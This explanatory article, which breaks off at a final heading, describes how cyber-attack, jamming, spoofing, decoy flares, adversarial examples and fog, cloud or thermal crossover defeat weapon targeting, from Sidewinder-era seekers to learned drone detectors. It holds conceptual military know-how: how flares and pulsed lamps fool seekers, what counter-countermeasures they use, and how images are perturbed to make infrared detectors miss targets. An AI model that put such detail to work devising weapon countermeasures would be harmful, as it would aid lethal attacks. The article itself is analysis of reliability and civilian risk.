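# How cyber-attack, sensor deception and bad weather defeat military AI targeting systems

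## How a weapon finds its target, and the ways it can fail

A targeting system is the combination of sensors, software and steering that a weapon uses to find and hit an object. Heat-seeking missiles, which entered service in the 1950s, followed a hot engine using a small infrared cell and simple circuits. Newer weapons, which people usually mean when they talk about military AI, carry cameras and a computer that runs a learned model. The makers of a learned model train it to recognise a tank, for example, by adjusting it on thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. In both generations, a physical signal has to travel from the target to the weapon, and something on board has to interpret it correctly. Cloud, an opponent's transmitter or an unfamiliar landscape can be enough to make one of these steps fail.

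### One engagement, step by step

An armed drone sent to attack a tank twenty kilometres away first has to get there. It can work out its position from satellite signals or, without them, by inertial navigation, which adds up measured accelerations and rotations from a known starting point. Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, but its error grows with time because each small measurement error carries over into the next estimate.

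Once the drone is over the area, its sensor starts to collect data. A camera, for instance, produces a grid of brightness values many times a second. Software called a detector draws a box around anything in the image that resembles a chosen kind of object, such as a vehicle, and gives each box a confidence score. Automatic target recognition then assigns the object to a class, such as a particular type of tank. Many current detectors do both jobs in one pass, but the distinction matters because a weapon can locate an object correctly and still misclassify it. Tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next so that the drone keeps following the same vehicle as it moves. Guidance turns the track into steering commands until impact. In a missile or other munition, the sensor and processing that find the target and steer towards it are called the seeker.

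Every step takes the previous step's output as given. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on robotic vehicles, describes how fake data entering a sensor can cause the perception software to estimate the surroundings wrongly, and how the planning and control software then acts on that estimate. The vehicle can therefore do something dangerous even when all the later stages work as designed.

### What the sensors measure

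A visible-light camera records light that surfaces reflect, at wavelengths of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres. It gives fine detail but needs light and clear air. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, usually at 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 micrometres. It works in complete darkness, but it relies on contrast, so a tank at about the same temperature as the ground behind it can disappear from the image. Both cameras record direction and brightness, but neither measures distance directly.

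Radar and laser sensors send out their own energy and time the echo. Radio waves and light travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after 20 millionths of a second has come from an object 3 kilometres away. Radar also measures the shift in the echo's frequency, which gives the object's speed towards or away from the sensor. Its longer wavelengths pass through cloud with little loss. Lasers produce a much sharper picture, but fog affects them almost as much as it affects cameras. With a laser-guided bomb, a soldier or aircraft points a laser at the target, and the bomb's seeker guides it towards the reflected spot without timing an echo.

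Unlike the other methods, satellite navigation measures nothing about the target. The receiver uses the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. The weapon then flies to coordinates that somebody supplied. If the target is a tank that has since driven away, the weapon will miss it even if the receiver works perfectly. The signals are also easy to jam because they come from about 20,000 kilometres up and arrive very faint, as Ukrainian gunners found with the American Excalibur shell.

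### Who chooses the target

The same sensor error can be harmless or lethal depending on what the software is allowed to do. Suppose low sun causes the detector to mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. If a person picks the target from a video feed, the software draws a wrong box on the screen, which the person may well ignore. With target lock, the operator has already chosen a tank, and the software keeps following it even after the radio link drops. The error then matters only if the track slips from the tank to the tractor. If the software chooses the target itself, mistaking the tractor for an armoured vehicle is enough to trigger an attack.

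American policy makes the same main distinction. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A subclass of autonomous weapons falls between the two, with an operator who supervises the weapon and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these categories depend on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication, and that international talks have no agreed definition.

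Real weapons do not fit these categories so neatly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives several examples. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it dives, had target lock, meaning they could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, found and attacked radar transmitters by itself, so software that chooses targets is not new and does not require a learned model. The Altius drone can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but its maker's chief executive has said that an operator must approve each attack. That restriction is a matter of policy and design, and an army under pressure could presumably relax it. According to Meduza (2026), armed forces until recently used machine vision at scale only to hold a target that an operator had picked.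 Meduza also reports that Ukrainian investigators believe the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 chose its own final target.

The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A person chooses the target, but the seeker still has to find it among whatever is in view, which is harder than the label suggests.

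Human review catches some errors. In September 1983 sunlight glinting off clouds led a Soviet early-warning system to signal an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. But Petrov had reason to doubt the warning and a few minutes to think. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Arthur Holland Michel, then a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, described a scenario in which a reconnaissance drone wrongly rates an area as almost free of civilians, and the soldiers who act on the rating have no reason to suspect it and no time to check it.

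### Four kinds of failure

The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attack, coding errors, human mistakes and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. Sorting these causes by what happens to the signal is more useful than listing them, because the effect on the signal largely determines the remedy.

A weapon can lose the signal that guides it. Fog scatters light before it reaches the camera, and an enemy can jam a receiver by drowning the wanted signal in a stronger one until nothing usable gets through. This kind of failure is detectable, so a designer can program the weapon to fall back on inertial navigation or break off the attack.

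The signal can be false. Spoofing means sending a signal that the receiver accepts as true, such as an imitation satellite signal that shifts the weapon's computed position. A decoy is an object or signal meant to be mistaken for a real target. During the Vietnam War, communist troops played recordings of vehicles beside microphones that American aircraft had dropped along jungle trails. The microphones worked properly, but the recordings drew bombs onto empty forest. A false signal leaves no interruption to trigger a fallback, so to detect the deception the weapon needs a second source of information that disagrees with the first.

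A model can also misread an intact signal, often without anyone intending it. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. In a 2025 collection from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, Jules Hurst gives the example of a model trained on faces in profile against a black background, which may do worse as soon as the background changes colour. Hurst also cites a 2019 experiment in which a Google model recognised vehicles on the road but made startling errors once they had rolled over. Accuracy still tends to fall as conditions move away from the training data, and this matters more for the small models that fit on a cheap drone. Hurst's conclusion that algorithms cannot generalise is too strong for the large vision models of 2026.

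War makes the problem worse, because nobody can collect training pictures of a battle that has not happened yet. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems will therefore suffer failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. The general type of failure is easier to anticipate than the particular scene that causes it. Any tester can predict trouble with fog, but far fewer would think of an example from Popular Science, in which an infrared sensor's software mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people. If testing has revealed that a camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers can watch for that error, but they would have no warning of the radiator error until after the shooting.

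An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a learned model misreads it. In a case recounted by Popular Science, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign to make the 3 look a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. Both the sign and the light reaching the camera were genuine. Adversarial examples differ from decoys mainly in that a good decoy, such as an inflatable tank, also fools human observers, while many adversarial examples look to a person like a slightly odd version of the real thing.

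Finally, an intruder or someone in the supply chain can compromise the computer by changing its software, stored data or model. The weapon can then fail even when the air is clear, the signals are genuine and the scene is familiar, and better sensors would not prevent this.

### Misses and false alarms

Any of these failures can cause a miss, where the system does not report a real target, or a false alarm, where it detects a target that isn't there. Somebody has to set the confidence score above which a detection counts. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses.

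The rarity of targets makes the choice harder than it looks. Say a detector examines 10,000 patches of ground, ten of which contain a tank. It finds nine of the ten, and it wrongly marks only one empty patch in 500. That sounds accurate, but there are 9,990 empty patches, so it raises about 20 false alarms, and roughly two out of three detections are wrong. Now raise the threshold until it wrongly marks one empty patch in 5,000. The false alarms drop to two, but perhaps the detector now finds only six of the tanks. (The numbers are invented; the pattern is general.)

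False detections appear to cause crashes even among self-driving cars, which drive on mapped public roads where hardly anyone is trying to deceive them. Cummings (2026) finds that by far the largest category of self-driving crashes involves possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist and the driver behind runs into it. Self-driving cars are rear-ended in 50% of their crashes, against around 30% for human drivers. Nobody knows what triggers the false detections, although there is some evidence that shadows do, and low sun may contribute.

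Which error is worse depends on its consequences. For a weapon, a miss usually wastes a munition, while a false alarm may kill someone who was not a target. Hurst, in the Modern War Institute collection, would let software that identifies objects run unsupervised only where the likely harm is small compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can limit the risk. A spam filter meets this standard, but a naval mine that sorts warships from other vessels would meet it only if its error rate were exceedingly small. Hurst doubts that even extensive testing can predict that rate for all circumstances.

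### Random faults and an opponent's choice

Reliability is the probability that a system works for a stated time under stated conditions. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model stays correct when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail, so it depends on the worst input an opponent can produce rather than on average performance in the conditions that happen to occur. A detector that fails on one image in 10,000 is very reliable, but it may fail every time if an opponent works out what those images have in common and can reproduce it.

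The difference shows up clearly in the arithmetic of an engagement. Treat sensing and detection as a single stage, which leaves five: navigate, detect, classify, track and guide. Let each succeed 95% of the time, given that the stages before it succeeded. Then the whole engagement succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

Five very good stages make a weapon that fails almost one time in four. Now let an opponent attack just one of them, say with a jammer that cuts navigation to 10%:

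0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08.

Perfecting the other four stages would raise this only to 10%, so the opponent needed to find only one stage that could be made to fail.

Test averages can hide this. Suppose a trial switches the jammer on in one run out of twenty. Navigation then averages about 91%, and the weapon as a whole about 74%, which is close to 77%. The 74% is correct for the trial's mix of conditions, but the figure falls to 8% in a battle where the jammer is always on.

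Firing more weapons works well against random faults but less well against jamming. If two drones each have an independent 77% chance of hitting, the chance of at least one hit is about 95%. If each drone's chance falls to 8%, it would take 18 drones to get back to 77%, even if their failures were independent. They probably are not, because the jammer that stopped the first drone is still transmitting when the second arrives. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

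## Heat-seeking missiles and decoy flares

Since the 1950s, engineers have tried both to fool heat-seeking missiles and to make them harder to fool, and the United States has declassified many of the early tests. The Sidewinder, which the US Navy began developing in the late 1940s, was the first heat-seeking missile used in combat. On 24 September 1958, Nationalist Chinese pilots near Taiwan fired Sidewinders at Communist MiG-17s that could outrun their own F-86s. According to *Freedoms Flying Snake*, a Marine Corps University Press history, the pilots shot down at least four MiGs and possibly six. The Soviet Union then produced a near-exact copy of the missile, the Atoll.

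A heat-seeking missile follows the heat an aircraft gives off, so it transmits no signal for the pilot to detect. The first warning may be the flash of the launch, a few seconds before impact.

### Getting a direction from a spinning disc

A single infrared cell registers how much infrared light reaches it, but not where the light comes from. White (2012), in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, a US Navy engineering text, describes the simplest solution, a small spinning disc called a reticle, placed where the optics form their image. Half of the disc is clear and half is opaque, so the light from a distant engine flickers as the disc turns. Light from an engine left of centre reaches the cell at a different point in the turn than light from an engine to the right, so the timing of the flicker gives the direction. The electronics use that timing to tilt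 the optics until the engine's image sits at the centre of the disc, where the flicker disappears.

A separate control loop moves the missile's fins to keep the bearing to the target constant. Two ships closing on a constant bearing will collide, and the same geometry takes the missile to where the aircraft will be.

Sunlit clouds and ground are often brighter than the engine, so designers divided the clear half of the disc into narrow spokes, each about as wide as the image of a distant engine. The engine's small image then flashes fully on and off as the spokes pass. In White's example, a disc with ten spoke cycles turning 100 times a second produces 1,000 flashes a second. A cloud covers several spokes at once, so the amount of its light that gets through stays roughly constant, and a filter tuned to the flash rate removes most of it. Toothman and Loughmiller (1971), in *F-4B and F-8 Flare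 Effectiveness Against the ATOLL Missile (AA-2)*, modelled this effect at the Naval Research Laboratory. At the peak of each flash, their simulated reticle passed all the light from a small image, compared with 61% of the light from an image wider than a spoke.

The design relied on the aircraft being the strongest small heat source in view. The sun can mislead the seeker because it is so bright that even a partly cancelled image of it may overwhelm an engine's signal. A fire or a compact patch of hot ground can also mislead the seeker, because its image passes through the spokes much as an engine's would.

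### Flares

Flares are designed to exploit the same assumption. When a flare and an engine are both in view, a simple seeker steers towards a point between them, weighted by their brightness. If the flare is ten times as bright as the engine, that point lies 91% of the way from the engine to the flare. As the flare falls behind, the point moves with it until the aircraft drops out of the seeker's view. Most heat-seeking missiles cannot search for a target again in flight, so the aircraft is then safe.

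The US Air Force tested flares against real missile seekers. According to the Foreign Technology Division's *HAVE CARGO Captive Flight Tests* (1974), an F-4 fighter carried one seeker from an Atoll missile and one from an American Falcon, flying one or five miles behind a B-52 bomber. Once the seekers had locked on, the B-52 released up to three flares, turned 40 degrees away and climbed, while the F-4 flew straight on. The crews ran more than 250 trials between December 1970 and February 1971, although some were not valid for one seeker or the other. The flares drew the seeker off in every valid trial but one, in which a single flare released at five miles seemed to burn badly and did not draw off the Falcon seeker.

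That near-perfect score makes the flares look more effective than they are. The B-52's exhaust was fairly cool, at about 325 to 420°C, so a single flare was about ten times as bright as the whole bomber in the Atoll's wavelength band and four times as bright in the Falcon's. A fighter at full power would have been much harder to outshine. The seekers also stayed on the F-4, so the trials could not reproduce the last seconds of a real attack, when the distance shrinks quickly and the geometry changes. Even without flares, the Atoll seeker often could not lock on to cool engines against a cloudy background until the F-4 was within four miles.

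Toothman and Loughmiller's simulation included the flight of the Atoll missile. Flares defeated it in most cases, sometimes by setting off its infrared fuse too early, but in many cases they worked only if the pilot released them within a narrow interval. Pilots therefore needed to know that a missile was coming, and few had an instrument that could detect one. When the SA-7, a Soviet shoulder-fired missile, appeared in Southeast Asia, the crews of small, slow aircraft fired flares from signal pistols, according to a contract report for AFAL, a US Air Force laboratory.

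### Comparing wavelengths and watching for sudden changes

A flare burns at thousands of degrees, far hotter than an engine, and a hotter object gives off a larger share of its radiation at short wavelengths. A seeker that measures brightness in two bands can use the ratio between them, which is in effect a measure of temperature, to tell a flare from an engine, however bright the flare is. Neither seeker in the B-52 trials did this, but the measurements show that it could have worked. The flare was ten times as bright as the bomber in the Atoll's band, at about 2 to 3 micrometres, but only four times as bright in the Falcon's, at about 4 to 5. The flare's ratio of short-wave to long-wave radiation was therefore about 2.5 times the bomber's.

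A missile can also look for a sudden rise in brightness. A flare has to reach full brightness very quickly, while it is still close to the aircraft, and an engine in steady flight does not brighten like that. Lighting an afterburner also causes a sudden jump, so a fast rise is weak evidence by itself, and White describes it as a trigger for the missile's other checks. Motion can also help distinguish the two, because a flare has no thrust and so slows sharply and falls while the aircraft flies on.

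Engineers call such checks counter-countermeasures. They depend on assumptions about how flares behave, and the other side can make flares that behave differently. Some decoys burn at lower temperatures and match an aircraft's spectrum better, though they are usually dimmer, and their brightness varies with altitude and speed. Others brighten more slowly. White explains that because no fielded system could identify the type of approaching missile, aircraft had to release a mixture of decoys and hope that one of them, or some combination, would work. Aircraft therefore had to carry more decoys, which added weight and took up space.

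A seeker can also be too closely fitted to the flares available to its designers. The blog post *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (2012) quotes an interview by the journalist Bill Sweetman with a veteran of a secret American unit that flew Soviet-type fighters in Nevada. The veteran recalled that in 1987 the AIM-9P version of the Sidewinder ignored American flares and went straight for the target, but chased Soviet flares, which were "dirty, and none of them looked the same". They differed in burn time, brightness and separation from the aircraft. This is one man's memory, and it doesn't include a count of trials. If the account is accurate, it is an example of distribution shift in a missile with hand-written rules.

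The war in Afghanistan showed what happened when one side's technology fell behind the other's. Afghan fighters first used SA-7 missiles, which had no defence against flares, so Soviet aircraft could easily defeat them. In 1986 the United States began supplying the newer Stinger. White writes that heavy losses then forced Soviet aircraft to fly at night or at high altitude, where their bombing was less accurate, and that the Soviet Union sped up its work on flares in response.

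### Lamps and lasers

An aircraft can carry only a limited number of flares. In the late 1960s engineers began developing another countermeasure, a powerful pulsing infrared source that stays on the aircraft and can run continuously. Designers of the early seekers had assumed that any flicker reaching the cell came from the seeker's own spinning reticle. The source adds its own flicker, and when its pulses arrive at the wrong point in the reticle's rotation, the electronics calculate a false direction. Engineers call the device a jammer, although it works by spoofing. A weak jammer may be worse than none, because the extra light lets a missile detect the aircraft from farther away.

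Missile designers responded by changing how the seeker scans. In conical scanning, the seeker's view sweeps in a small circle instead of pointing straight ahead. A target well off centre is then out of view for part of each sweep, including the part when the false pulses would do the most harm. Designers also moved to longer wavelengths, where it is harder to build a bright enough source.

A test in the early 1970s nonetheless seemed to show that the lamps still worked. The US military fired 17 Redeye missiles, which used conical scanning, at a target drone with its jammer switched on, and all 17 missed. The crew switched the jammer off for the 18th shot, and the missile hit. If the true chance of a hit with the jammer on had been above about 16%, 17 straight misses would have happened less than one time in twenty, so the result was strong evidence about the Redeye but poor evidence about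 other missiles. White reports that the wide misses came from an overloaded stage in the electronics that only the Redeye had, and that the Redeye worked at a shorter wavelength, where the jammer had an advantage. Later missiles with conical scanning missed less often and by smaller distances. Firing more Redeyes would have narrowed the margin of error but would not have shown whether other missiles would fail in the same way.

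Lasers made up for the lamps' lack of brightness by concentrating the light. A lamp that covers every direction around the aircraft, in a band 30 degrees high, spreads its power over about 3.3 steradians, the unit of solid angle. A beam one degree wide (an illustrative figure) covers about 0.00024 steradians, so the same power would be nearly 14,000 times as intense at the missile. Light that intense can scatter off small imperfections in the seeker's optics and reach the detector even when the seeker is not pointing at the laser. This defeats conical scanning, which relies on keeping out light from outside the field of view.

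The drawback of laser jamming is that the beam has to hit the front of an approaching missile. The system needs a warning sensor to detect the launch and a tracker to keep the beam on the missile, and in Iraq some missiles were launched from less than a kilometre away. A more sensitive warning sensor misses fewer launches but gives more false alarms, and cities are full of lights and heat sources that can set it off. Laboratory tests of laser jamming went well in the mid-1970s, but in 2012 White still described producing enough power and pointing the beam as difficult. White expected missile designers to respond with detectors that could withstand laser pulses and seekers that would steer towards the laser.

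### Imaging seekers and learned recognition

An imaging seeker replaces the single cell and reticle with a grid of detectors, 128 by 128 in the current Sidewinder, the AIM-9X. An object's position on the grid gives its direction, so a pulsing lamp has no reticle timing to imitate. The seeker can also measure shape. A conventional flare appears as a hot spot with a trail, while a nearby aircraft has wings, a body and engines in fixed positions relative to one another.

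An aircraft's shape is only visible at short range, however. If the grid covers a field of view three degrees wide (again an illustrative figure), a 15-metre aircraft seen from the side would span about 37 pixels at one kilometre but fewer than four at ten kilometres, too few to show wings. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) surveys methods for finding such specks, from traditional filters to deep neural networks. One family of methods treats each image as the sum of a smooth, repetitive background and a few bright points, and calculates which split fits best. A neural network instead learns which patterns separate a distant aircraft from cloud edges or birds.

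Such a network is vulnerable to distribution shift because, as the survey notes, the infrared background of the sky changes with time, place and climate. Scattered sunlight matters most at wavelengths below 3 micrometres, and heat from the air matters most above 4. Learned infrared detectors are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) made small changes to the target area of infrared images so that a neural-network detector missed targets an expert could still recognise. The attack altered pixels in a stored image, which a pilot cannot do to an approaching missile. A real decoy must work through actual heat, in moving air and from a changing angle, and the details of seekers in service are secret. The experiment therefore shows that learned infrared detectors can miss targets that people recognise, but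 not that a flare could make them do so.

Heat-seeking missiles remain dangerous to modern aircraft. Iran shot down an American F-15E in early April 2026, and experts quoted in Associated Press' *US military jets hit in Iran war are the first shot down* (2026) thought a shoulder-fired missile was the most likely cause. American forces had flown more than 13,000 missions in the war by then, so losses were rare. But the number of missions is a poor guide to how well flares work, because it does not show how many heat-seeking missiles Iran fired. Houston Cantwell, a retired US Air Force general, said in RFE/RL's *Even Top US Jets Face Risks* that flares and similar defences "are not 100 percent effective".

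White expected this, writing, "All missiles can (eventually) be countered." Countermeasures can be too, so time and cost are what matter. Each fix to the seeker has made the missile more expensive for the opponent to defeat. A single bright flare was enough against the Atoll, but later missiles required mixed salvos or a laser with its own warning and tracking system.

Cheaper targets are sometimes harder for heat-seeking missiles to hit. A video released in August 2026 shows a Russian Ka-52 helicopter firing a missile at a Ukrainian FP-1 long-range drone and missing. UNN's *The Russian Ka-52 failed to shoot down the Ukrainian FP-1* (2026) suggests that the drone may have given off too little heat for the seeker. The video's caption identifies the missile as a heat-seeking Igla, but the footage confirms neither the missile type nor the cause of the miss. The crew continued the attack with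 the helicopter's cannon, which takes longer and needs more careful aim.

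## Cloud, fog and smoke: precision bombing over Kosovo in 1999

On 24 March 1999 NATO began a 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Most of NATO's precision weapons worked only if a pilot or a camera could see the target, and cloud hid the targets for much of the spring. Cohen and Shelton (2000), the US defence secretary and the country's highest-ranking military officer, told Congress that cloud had covered at least half the sky more than 70% of the time. Aircraft could strike unimpeded on only 24 of the 78 days.

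RAND, an American research institute, gave a slightly lower figure of 21 good days in *Disjointed War* (2002), presumably because its researchers defined a good day differently. They also found that bad weather stopped 3,766 planned sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). NATO planned 45,935 sorties in total, according to Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), so the weather stopped about 8% of them. The disruption was worse at the start. Only four of the first nine days suited laser-guided bombs, and over those nine days more than half of each night's strike aircraft returned with their weapons unused. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported from Kosovo's capital, Pristina, that the weather first showed signs of improving on the morning of 2 April, but the clouds closed in again about an hour after the first daylight bombing.

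Cloud can interrupt a laser-guided attack while the crew is finding the target, usually with a camera in a pod under the aircraft, or while they are keeping a laser on it until the bomb lands. Lambeth writes that an aircraft's manoeuvres sometimes put cloud between its pod and the target, which blocked the beam and left the bomb to fall unguided. He lists this among the causes of unintended damage and civilian deaths.

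Bad weather far from the target could also stop a strike. A strike needed usable conditions at the bombers' base, the base of their supporting aircraft, the refuelling area and the target. If each were clear 80% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, all four would be clear at once only 41% of the time. Cohen and Shelton describe mornings when fog at Aviano, in Italy, kept support aircraft on the ground and commanders cancelled missions whose bombers were already in the air.

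### Satellite-guided bombs

The United States could bomb fixed targets through cloud with the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an ordinary bomb with an $18,000 tail kit that steers it to a set of coordinates using satellite navigation. Cloud barely affects the satellites' radio waves, because they are about 20 centimetres long and cloud droplets are only about a hundredth of a millimetre across. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, JDAM was often the only weapon that commanders could rely on in the Balkan weather.

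JDAMs were scarce in 1999. Only the B-2 bomber could carry them, and B-2s flying from Missouri dropped 656 in 45 sorties. That was about 2% of the roughly 28,000 munitions that NATO used, excluding Tomahawk cruise missiles. During the campaign, the general commanding US Air Combat Command said it was "touch and go" whether the stock would run out before the next delivery.

A satellite-guided bomb also needs a stationary target. Yugoslav tanks moved at night or in bad weather and hid under trees and in villages. After the war the Pentagon reported strikes on 120 tanks and self-propelled guns, NATO's military headquarters reported 93, and *Newsweek* reported 14. *Disjointed War* blames the poor results on terrain, strict rules on identifying targets, and delays between spotting a vehicle and attacking it, as well as on cloud. Air attacks on ground forces increased in late May, when the skies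 cleared, but by then the number of American strike aircraft had almost tripled, so it is hard to say how much the weather contributed.

By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, JDAMs were plentiful. Haulman (2003), in *Weather in Air Campaigns, 1990-2003*, a US Air Force history, reports that the coalition dropped more than 3,000 by 5 April. Weather made only 4% of sorties ineffective, although there was significant low cloud or dust on 14 of 31 days. Haulman gives much of the credit to better forecasting, which let planners match weapons to conditions. The air commander still ordered pilots to bring their bombs back if they could not see their targets, because coordinates do not show who is there. Satellite guidance works through cloud but can be jammed.

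### How the air removes contrast

A camera finds a vehicle by the difference in brightness between the vehicle and its background. Fog and cloud consist of water droplets, each of which scatters or absorbs some of the light that reaches it. The area that one droplet blocks, multiplied by the number of droplets in a given volume, gives the extinction coefficient β, which measures how quickly light is lost with distance. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of what is left, so contrast falls exponentially:

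C(R) = C0·exp(−βR)

Here C0 is the contrast close up and R is the distance. Fog also scatters daylight into the camera from the side, which brightens the whole picture. The formula accounts for this when the target is seen against the horizon sky. Contrast falls even faster when the target is seen against ground darker than the fog.

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps only 2% of its contrast. Since exp(−3.9) is about 0.02, visibility is about 3.9/β. At a visibility of 1 km, β is 3.9 per kilometre, and a target 500 m away keeps exp(−1.95), or about 14%, of its contrast. At a visibility of 10 km, the same target keeps about 82%.

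A laser on the aircraft does worse because its light must travel to the target and back to a seeker. If each trip is 500 m through the thicker fog, 14% of the light gets through each way, or about 2% overall. In cloud with a visibility of 50 m (an illustrative figure), a layer only 100 m thick leaves 0.04% of the contrast, so pilots in a patchy sky had a clear view one moment and none the next.

### Fog, rain, snow, dust and smoke

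How much a particle blocks or scatters light depends largely on its size compared with the wavelength. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre, the lasers that guide bombs about one micrometre, and the radiation that many thermal cameras record about ten. Most particles in ordinary smoke are smaller than a micrometre, so they scatter visible and laser light strongly but let much of the thermal radiation through. Fog droplets are often ten micrometres across or more, so a thermal camera loses most of its advantage in fog. Raindrops are far larger than all three wavelengths and affect them about equally, but a cubic metre of air contains many fewer raindrops than fog droplets.

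| Condition | Visible camera | Thermal camera | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and cloud | Severe loss | Better in thin fog, little better in thick fog or cloud | Severe loss, plus stray reflections from droplets |
| Rain | Moderate loss | Moderate loss; wet surfaces drift towards one temperature | Moderate loss |
| Snow | Heavy loss while falling; lying snow hides shapes | Heavy loss while falling; lying snow hides warm surfaces | Heavy loss and stray reflections |
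| Blown dust | Severe loss | Severe loss in coarse dust, less in fine dust | Severe loss |
| Smoke | Severe loss | Often slight, unless the smoke is hot or made to block infrared | Severe loss |

Armies take advantage of these effects. Haulman recounts that sandstorms in late March 2003 hampered American A-10 aircraft and Apache helicopters, and that Iraqi armoured columns took the opportunity to move south from Baghdad. The usual solution to all five conditions is radar, which uses much longer waves.

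### Thermal crossover

A thermal camera can lose a target in perfectly clear air. A parked tank and the soil around it warm and cool at different rates. Suppose the hull is 4°C colder than the soil before dawn and 8°C warmer at midday. At some point in the morning the two temperatures must match, and they match again as the hull cools in the evening. Engineers call this thermal crossover. C0 is then zero, so the contrast is zero at every distance. (Strictly, the radiation has to match, and that depends on the surface material as well as the temperature.)

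If the temperature difference between a tank and the soil changes by 4°C an hour, and the camera needs half a degree to pick out the tank, the tank is hard to find for about 15 minutes as the difference passes through zero. A running engine stays hot throughout, and different parts of a vehicle match the soil's temperature at different times, so mainly parked vehicles disappear completely. Overcast weather can make this period much longer, because without sunshine the tank and the soil may stay within a degree of each other for hours. Cities cause the opposite problem, because their buildings heat up unevenly and the warm patches confuse infrared sensors.

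### Measuring detectors in bad weather

In fog, a learned detector may report nothing, without the warning about poor visibility that a human observer could give. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, measured how fog affects detection using 318 videos of drones filmed from the ground in clear weather. They trained a common detector, YOLOv5m, on the clear images, then added simulated fog at ten levels to the 91 test videos. Simulation let them change the fog while keeping the scene and the drone's position the same.

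The detector was scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the detector finds more targets, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes. The score fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog. It fell most steeply in light to moderate fog, mainly because the detector missed drones or gave them lower confidence scores. In one example frame, it found the drone at only the two lightest of ten fog levels.

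The 96% probably depends a good deal on how the researchers made the fog. They had no distance measurements for the videos, so they made the fog thickest at the centre of each image and thinner towards the edges. The camera operators had kept the drones near the centre, so most targets were in the thickest fog. The ten fog levels do not correspond to visibilities in metres, and the result is not a prediction for a real foggy day. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) takes a more physical approach with road images and laser scans. It uses the distance to each object, so the simulated fog hides far objects more than near ones.

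Rain and blur can be just as damaging. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which Munir and colleagues applied rain, noise and motion blur to images of drones. The best detector lost up to 51 points out of 100 in torrential rain and 77 under strong motion blur. Blur may well be the more common problem for a camera on a fast, shaking drone.

Thermal detectors show a different pattern. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tests them on infrared images with simulated weather and sensor faults. One version scored about 66 out of 100 on clean images, 56 in simulated fog, 31 with random sensor noise and 10 in simulated snow. Fog lowered the score least, but in a real thermal image it weakens the target's signal while the sensor's noise stays the same, so the two problems occur together. *Degraded Infrared Small Object Detection via Degradation-Adapted Physics-Guided Restoration* (2026) therefore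 combines them in 128,000 pairs of clean and degraded images. The sensor fault it adds is non-uniformity, in which neighbouring pixels respond differently to the same heat. About 92% of the labelled objects are aircraft and the rest are ships, so the images provide little evidence about detecting tanks.

Evidence from real weather is scarcer, because people struggle to label objects they can barely see. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) includes drone photographs taken in real haze, dense fog and snow. In the dense fog, detectors confused parts of the background with targets. In a scene with both snow and fog, every method missed the buses, whose snow-covered roofs no longer looked like those in the training data. These are a few example scenes, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

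### What training can recover

Training a detector on images of bad weather can improve its performance in those conditions. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second copy of their detector on a mixture of clear and foggy images. It scored higher than the first at every fog level, by up to 0.32, but 9.1% lower in clear air, and it still failed in the thickest fog. Munir and colleagues found that training on simulated bad weather raised YOLOv5's score in rain by 35 points.

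Both tests used the same kind of artificial weather for training and scoring, which makes the method look better than it would in real weather. Gains on real fog appear much smaller. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite two systems designed for fog that beat their closest rivals on real foggy images by only 1.5 and 2.1 points. The comparison is not quite fair, since those rivals were already good at fog and the clear-trained YOLOv5m was not, but results on real fog are still more useful to a weapon's buyer.

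Another remedy is to clean up the image before the detector receives it. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which training on bad-weather data generally worked better than restoring the images first. This is probably because restoration programs are designed to make a picture look clear, while a detector needs the details that separate a vehicle from a rock. The infrared study with 128,000 image pairs builds restoration into the detector to try to avoid this problem. However, that study has a clean original for every degraded image, which is not available for images taken in real fog.

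### Why software cannot restore a lost signal

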